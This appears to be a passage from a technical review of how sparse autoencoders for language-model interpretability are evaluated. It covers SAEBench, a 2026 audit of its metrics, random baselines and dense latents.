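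On GPT-2 small, larger and sparser SAEs did better on this test. In the best case, the model had a lower loss than a bigram model, which predicts the next token from the current one alone, so the token patterns captured more than the current token's identity. But most of what the SAE's reconstruction contributed remained unexplained. The test can't show how much of this is due to the latents and how much to N2G's simple patterns.

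English descriptions can express much more than token patterns, but simulating latents from them has still raised the model's loss. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, ran a similar test on Pythia 160M, a small open language model. They mainly used a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the output of one of the model's feedforward blocks from the block's input. Llama 3 8B read each latent's explanation and the text, and rated from zero to ten how strongly the latent should fire. With all 32,768 latents simulated, the model's loss matched that of a version trained on 10–15% of the data. Setting the block's output to zero gave about the same loss. An SAE on the residual stream gave similar results.

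The main cause was false positives. Only 32 of the 32,768 latents are active on a token, so a simulator that correctly rejects 99% of the inactive ones still wrongly marks about 320 as active. The actual rejection rate was around 80%, which gives more than 6,500 false positives per token. Paulo and Belrose corrected for this by adjusting the predictions for each latent to match how rarely it actually fired, but this also removed many correct predictions. Their result supports OpenAI's emphasis on precision, and shows that an explanation can sound right and still be far too imprecise to replace the latent.

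More recent work does not use individual latents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) examines a method in which one copy of a language model describes an activation in words and another rebuilds the activation from the description.

### Where the measures disagree

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, all four measures generally improved with width. They disagreed about k and about which layer of GPT-2 small is best:

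| Measure | Larger k | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream loss | Better | Worse |
| Probe loss | Better, then worse | Better |
| Explainability (N2G) | Worse | Worse |
| Ablation sparsity | Better, then worse | Better |

With a larger k, each token also activates latents that fit it less well, which probably makes their token patterns harder to find. The layer results may arise because early layers are still close to the input tokens, which N2G patterns describe, while later layers follow more processing, so they can better represent what the text is about, and are closer to the output. A researcher would therefore tend to choose an early layer if using N2G alone and a late one if using probe loss.

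The trends with k stop holding near k = 512, where SAEs rely on dense latents, which fire on a large share of tokens. In the extreme case, an SAE would learn the k directions that explain the most variance. To detect such solutions, the team measured how often the 768 most active latents in each SAE fired. Dense latents began to dominate at around k = 256 and were much more common at k = 512. Probe loss and ablation sparsity both got worse at k = 512, and extra width reduced MSE much less than at smaller k.

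N2G gave a misleadingly good score in one of these cases. In an SAE with 2,048 latents and k = 512, the average latent is active on a quarter of all tokens, compared with about 0.1% in an SAE with 32,768 latents and k = 32. For a latent active on a quarter of tokens, a pattern that matches every token would have perfect recall and about 25% precision without explaining anything. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this happens because precision and recall treat a latent as either on or off. Explanation reconstruction avoids the problem by using the actual activation values.

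Dense latents are not always a sign of failure, though. The team noticed that some of the densest latents in GPT-2 small came in pairs with nearly opposite directions, and guessed that training had gone wrong. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found such pairs in several SAEs in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. To test where dense latents come from, they removed those latents' directions from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had very few dense latents, which suggests that dense latents reflect something in the model. A pair of opposite latents can represent one quantity that can be positive or negative, such as position in a text.

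One pair of latents that Sun and colleagues studied helps regulate how confident the model is in its next prediction. The pair has a clear function, but its activations follow no readable token pattern, so it would probably score badly on N2G. It might also score badly on ablation sparsity, because a change in overall confidence can shift logits across the whole vocabulary.

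## What later benchmarks adopted, and how well the measures held up

In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues released SAEBench, which became the usual benchmark for SAEs. They used it to compare more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on eight evaluations. They trained these SAEs, which had about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and of the much smaller Pythia-160M. Like Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, they wanted to measure more than reconstruction error and sparsity, but they left out one of the four measures OpenAI had proposed and used different versions of the other three.

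### What SAEBench took from OpenAI

SAEBench's main score for downstream loss is loss recovered, which uses the zero-ablation baseline that Leo Gao had objected to. The objection matters little here because the benchmark mostly compares SAEs on the same layer of the same model.

OpenAI's probe loss became sparse probing, and Karvonen and colleagues credit Gao and colleagues with adapting that method to SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues' version has 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography. For each task, they average every latent's activation over a passage and pick the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples. They then train a classifier on that latent and measure its accuracy on new passages. Because the passages are new, a latent doesn't score higher for fitting the training examples by luck, though a wide SAE still has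 more latents to choose from.

The sparse probing scores fell within a narrow range, and OpenAI had similarly found its own probe measure noisy. TopK had outperformed ReLU on GPT-2 small, but it did not clearly do so here. Among SAEs with 65,000 latents, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 scored best.

To measure explainability, SAEBench follows a method by Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues that uses English descriptions instead of N2G's token patterns. GPT-4o mini reads passages that activate a latent and describes what they have in common. It then uses the description to predict which of 14 other passages activate the latent. Ten of the 14 are random, so always answering "no" scores 71% if the latent is inactive on all ten.

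Random passages are also a weak test of precision. The description "stop" is too broad for the latent that fires only on "don't stop" and "can't stop", but it would rarely cause a wrong prediction because few random passages contain the word.

SAEBench has no equivalent of ablation sparsity, which measures how many output tokens a latent affects, though Karvonen and colleagues describe the measure in an appendix on earlier work.

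### Testing whether latents keep concepts apart

Most of the other evaluations test whether an SAE gives separate concepts separate latents. One of them measures feature absorption, which can happen when one concept implies another. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a latent for each concept needs two active latents to represent a pig. It needs only one if it instead learns a latent for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs". The SAE is then sparser, but its mammal latent unexpectedly fails to fire on pigs. SAEBench tests for absorption using the first letters of words. A latent for words that start with S might fire on 95% of them and miss an arbitrary 5%.

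Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data. Suppose all the professors in the training texts are men and all the nurses are women, so that the classifier learns to rely on gender as well as profession. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the classifier on balanced data. With A for accuracy, the score is

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_unbiased − A_biased)

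where A_unbiased comes from a classifier trained on profession alone. If ablation raises accuracy from 60% to 74% and the unbiased classifier reaches 95%, the score is 14/35, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several classifiers, such as one for each profession. Ablating the latents for "dentist" should reduce the dentist classifier's accuracy without affecting the others. The score is the drop in the dentist classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the others. SCR and TPP are both based on work by Samuel Marks and colleagues on removing bias from classifiers, not on OpenAI's paper. They measure what an ablation changes, whereas ablation sparsity measures how widely its effects spread.

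Another evaluation, RAVEL, tests whether researchers can edit one fact by changing latents. For example, they might try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

Matryoshka SAEs did best overall, leading on five of the eight evaluations (absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP), especially at an L0 of 40 to 200. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, first from a small group of latents, then from larger groups that include the small one, and finally from all of them. This pushes common, general concepts into the small group.

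Their reconstructions were slightly worse than those of TopK and of BatchTopK, a variant that lets some tokens use more latents than others. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction and L0 would not have chosen them. But on Pythia-160M, they no longer led on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the smaller model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

### The disagreement over width

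In OpenAI's experiments, all four measures generally improved with width. Karvonen and colleagues found the same for loss recovered and explanation scores as width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 latents. But absorption got worse for every kind of SAE (only slightly for Matryoshka), and SCR got worse for most. They saw the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs from Google DeepMind with up to a million latents, where TPP also got worse.

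These results don't directly contradict OpenAI's, because OpenAI did not use the scores that fell. A wider SAE may well reconstruct activations better and have latents that are easier to describe, but also split each concept among more latents. Ablating a fixed number of them would then remove less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues favor this kind of explanation. They also tried ablating from 5 to 500 latents, and SCR still fell with width for most kinds of SAE.

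Some of the decline may come from too little training for the wider SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues trained every SAE on 500 million tokens, regardless of width, and note that wider ones may benefit from more. OpenAI's scaling law for width, by contrast, describes SAEs trained until they stopped improving.

### The 2026 audit

A year later, Chanin (2026), a co-author of SAEBench, audited six of the benchmark's evaluations in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found serious faults in SCR and TPP. The six included a newer version of sparse probing, based on work by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, which uses 113 datasets instead of five and fits its classifiers more carefully.

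To measure noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. If s is the standard deviation of the five scores, then two SAEs with one run each must differ by at least

2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93 s

before the difference is reliable at the 95% level. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy. The 2.78 replaces the usual 1.96 because five runs give only a rough estimate of s.

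| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents ablated | 0.094 | 0.083 |

On TPP, an SAE would need nearly double this one's score before a single run could show that it was better.

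A measure with little noise can still be consistently wrong, so Chanin also needed SAEs of known quality. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) had created artificial activations by adding directions from a set of 16,384 features, many arranged in hierarchies like that of pigs and mammals. Because they chose the directions, they could check how closely an SAE's latents matched them.

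Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and compared their ranking on each measure with their ranking by how well they matched the true features. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. For concepts that the SAEs could be expected to learn, sparse probing had correlations between 0.48 and 0.87. TPP with 10 latents had a correlation of −0.03. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with 10 latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with 10 latents, a perfect SAE built from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

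Chanin then trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored each at 28 checkpoints. With 500 latents ablated, SCR and TPP scores both fell during training, as if training made the SAEs worse. With 10 ablated, SCR still fell for two of the four SAEs.

The checkpoints also showed how well each measure separates SAEs. MSE varied 14.2 times as much between the four SAEs as between checkpoints of the same SAE. The ratio was 5.4 to 6.6 for probing on 113 datasets, 2.8 to 4.2 for the original sparse probing, and 1.8 for explanation scores.

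Researchers usually compare SAEs that are much more alike. When Chanin trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds each, only 7 of 34 scores differed by clearly more than chance would explain. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On SCR with 10 latents, a different SAE scored best for each seed.

The audit weakens SAEBench's argument about width, and the decline in TPP is now only weak evidence for it. Karvonen and colleagues mainly ran SCR with 20 latents, a setting at which it still tended to rise with true quality on the synthetic data. However, SCR also fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin did not audit absorption, so the absorption result is unaffected, but it comes from a test on the first letters of words.

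### Separating SAEs and measuring their quality

MSE separates SAEs most cleanly, but it isn't necessarily the best measure of their quality. L0, for example, would separate an SAE with k = 50 from one with k = 100 almost perfectly without showing which was better.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that reconstruction and feature recovery could rank SAEs in opposite ways on their synthetic data. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed the activations best but matched the true features poorly.

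Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more. Most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well, but Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed them better while matching the true features less closely, apparently because they exploited accidental overlaps between directions. This supports OpenAI's argument more strongly than the k = 1 example does, because these SAEs have an ordinary width and researchers train them in practice.

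Even the best SAEs detected the true features less well than classifiers trained on labeled activations. Matryoshka SAEs peaked at an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 0.88, while the classifiers reached 0.974. This was on data that suited SAEs unusually well, since every feature was a single direction.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) used simpler data with 3,200 independent features, and SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents. It tested TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU, which learns a firing threshold for each latent. All four had the same target L0 and a normalized MSE of about 0.29, but TopK recovered 43% of the features while the other three recovered only 7–9%. The features those three recovered were almost all among the most frequent. Matryoshka may have done badly because the data had no hierarchy for it to learn.

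### Random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, but researchers can check whether a measure distinguishes a trained SAE from a partly random one. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at random values. With a frozen decoder, the latents' directions stayed random and only the encoder learned. With a frozen encoder, only the firing thresholds and the decoder learned. With a "soft-frozen" decoder, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are their results for BatchTopK at an L0 of 160, where explained variance is 1 minus normalized MSE:

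| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs. No single baseline does well on every measure. In 30 comparisons on each measure, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for probing and 20 for RAVEL.

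The baselines are also less random than they sound. Probing uses only the encoder, which learns freely when the decoder is frozen. The frozen encoder is therefore the better control for probing, and its score of 0.638 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues got from raw residual channels. A soft-frozen direction can also move far enough to matter. If its cosine similarity with its starting point is 0.8, its similarity with a direction perpendicular to that starting point can still reach 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

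Even so, the gaps are small. Using a random encoder lowers probing accuracy by only about eight percentage points, and the soft-frozen SAE had an explanation score of 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one. A high score on these measures therefore means little unless researchers also report a random baseline's score.

Chanin tried a harsher control, shuffling the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE so that latents wrote one another's directions. The score for probing on 113 datasets stayed at 0.881 and the explanation score at 0.790, while RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Probing and explanation scores, like OpenAI's probe loss and N2G scores, depend only on when latents fire, so they can't detect a broken decoder. Downstream loss would show the fault immediately, so it is worth reporting alongside these scores.

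Karvonen and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the SAE. They trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random initial weights. The SAEs for the trained model did much better on sparse probing and SCR, but only slightly better on explanation scores. A random model's activations still depend on the current token, so a latent can fire on one particular word and be easy to describe. A good explanation score is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

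### Practice in late 2026

Concern about absorption has changed how researchers train SAEs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a set of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the team used a version of the Matryoshka loss, which earlier work had found to reduce absorption. They also added a penalty that prevented latents from firing very often. The penalty may be a drawback if, as Sun and colleagues found, such dense latents reflect something in the model.

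SCR and TPP are still in use. Gupte, Cai and colleagues reported both in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* in November 2026, six months after the audit, but their main measure of whether individual latents were useful was sparse probing. They trained Pythia-160M on its own output for five rounds and tested whether an SAE made for the original model still worked. As a control, they trained another copy on real text.

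Further training of the SAE largely restored its reconstructions. But classifiers that used only its top few latents still did worse than in the control, while classifiers that used all the latents did about as well. The information was still there, but spread over more latents. Gupte and colleagues explain with a simplified linear autoencoder why reconstruction can miss this. If W is the decoder and Q is a rotation that mixes the latents, then

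(WQ)(WQ)ᵀ = WWᵀ

so the reconstruction stays exactly the same, even though a concept that used to occupy one latent may now occupy many.

SCR also showed damage at most settings, while TPP stayed near zero or changed sign. Gupte and colleagues suggest that the measures capture different properties and need not move together. Given the audit, TPP may be too unreliable to show a pattern.
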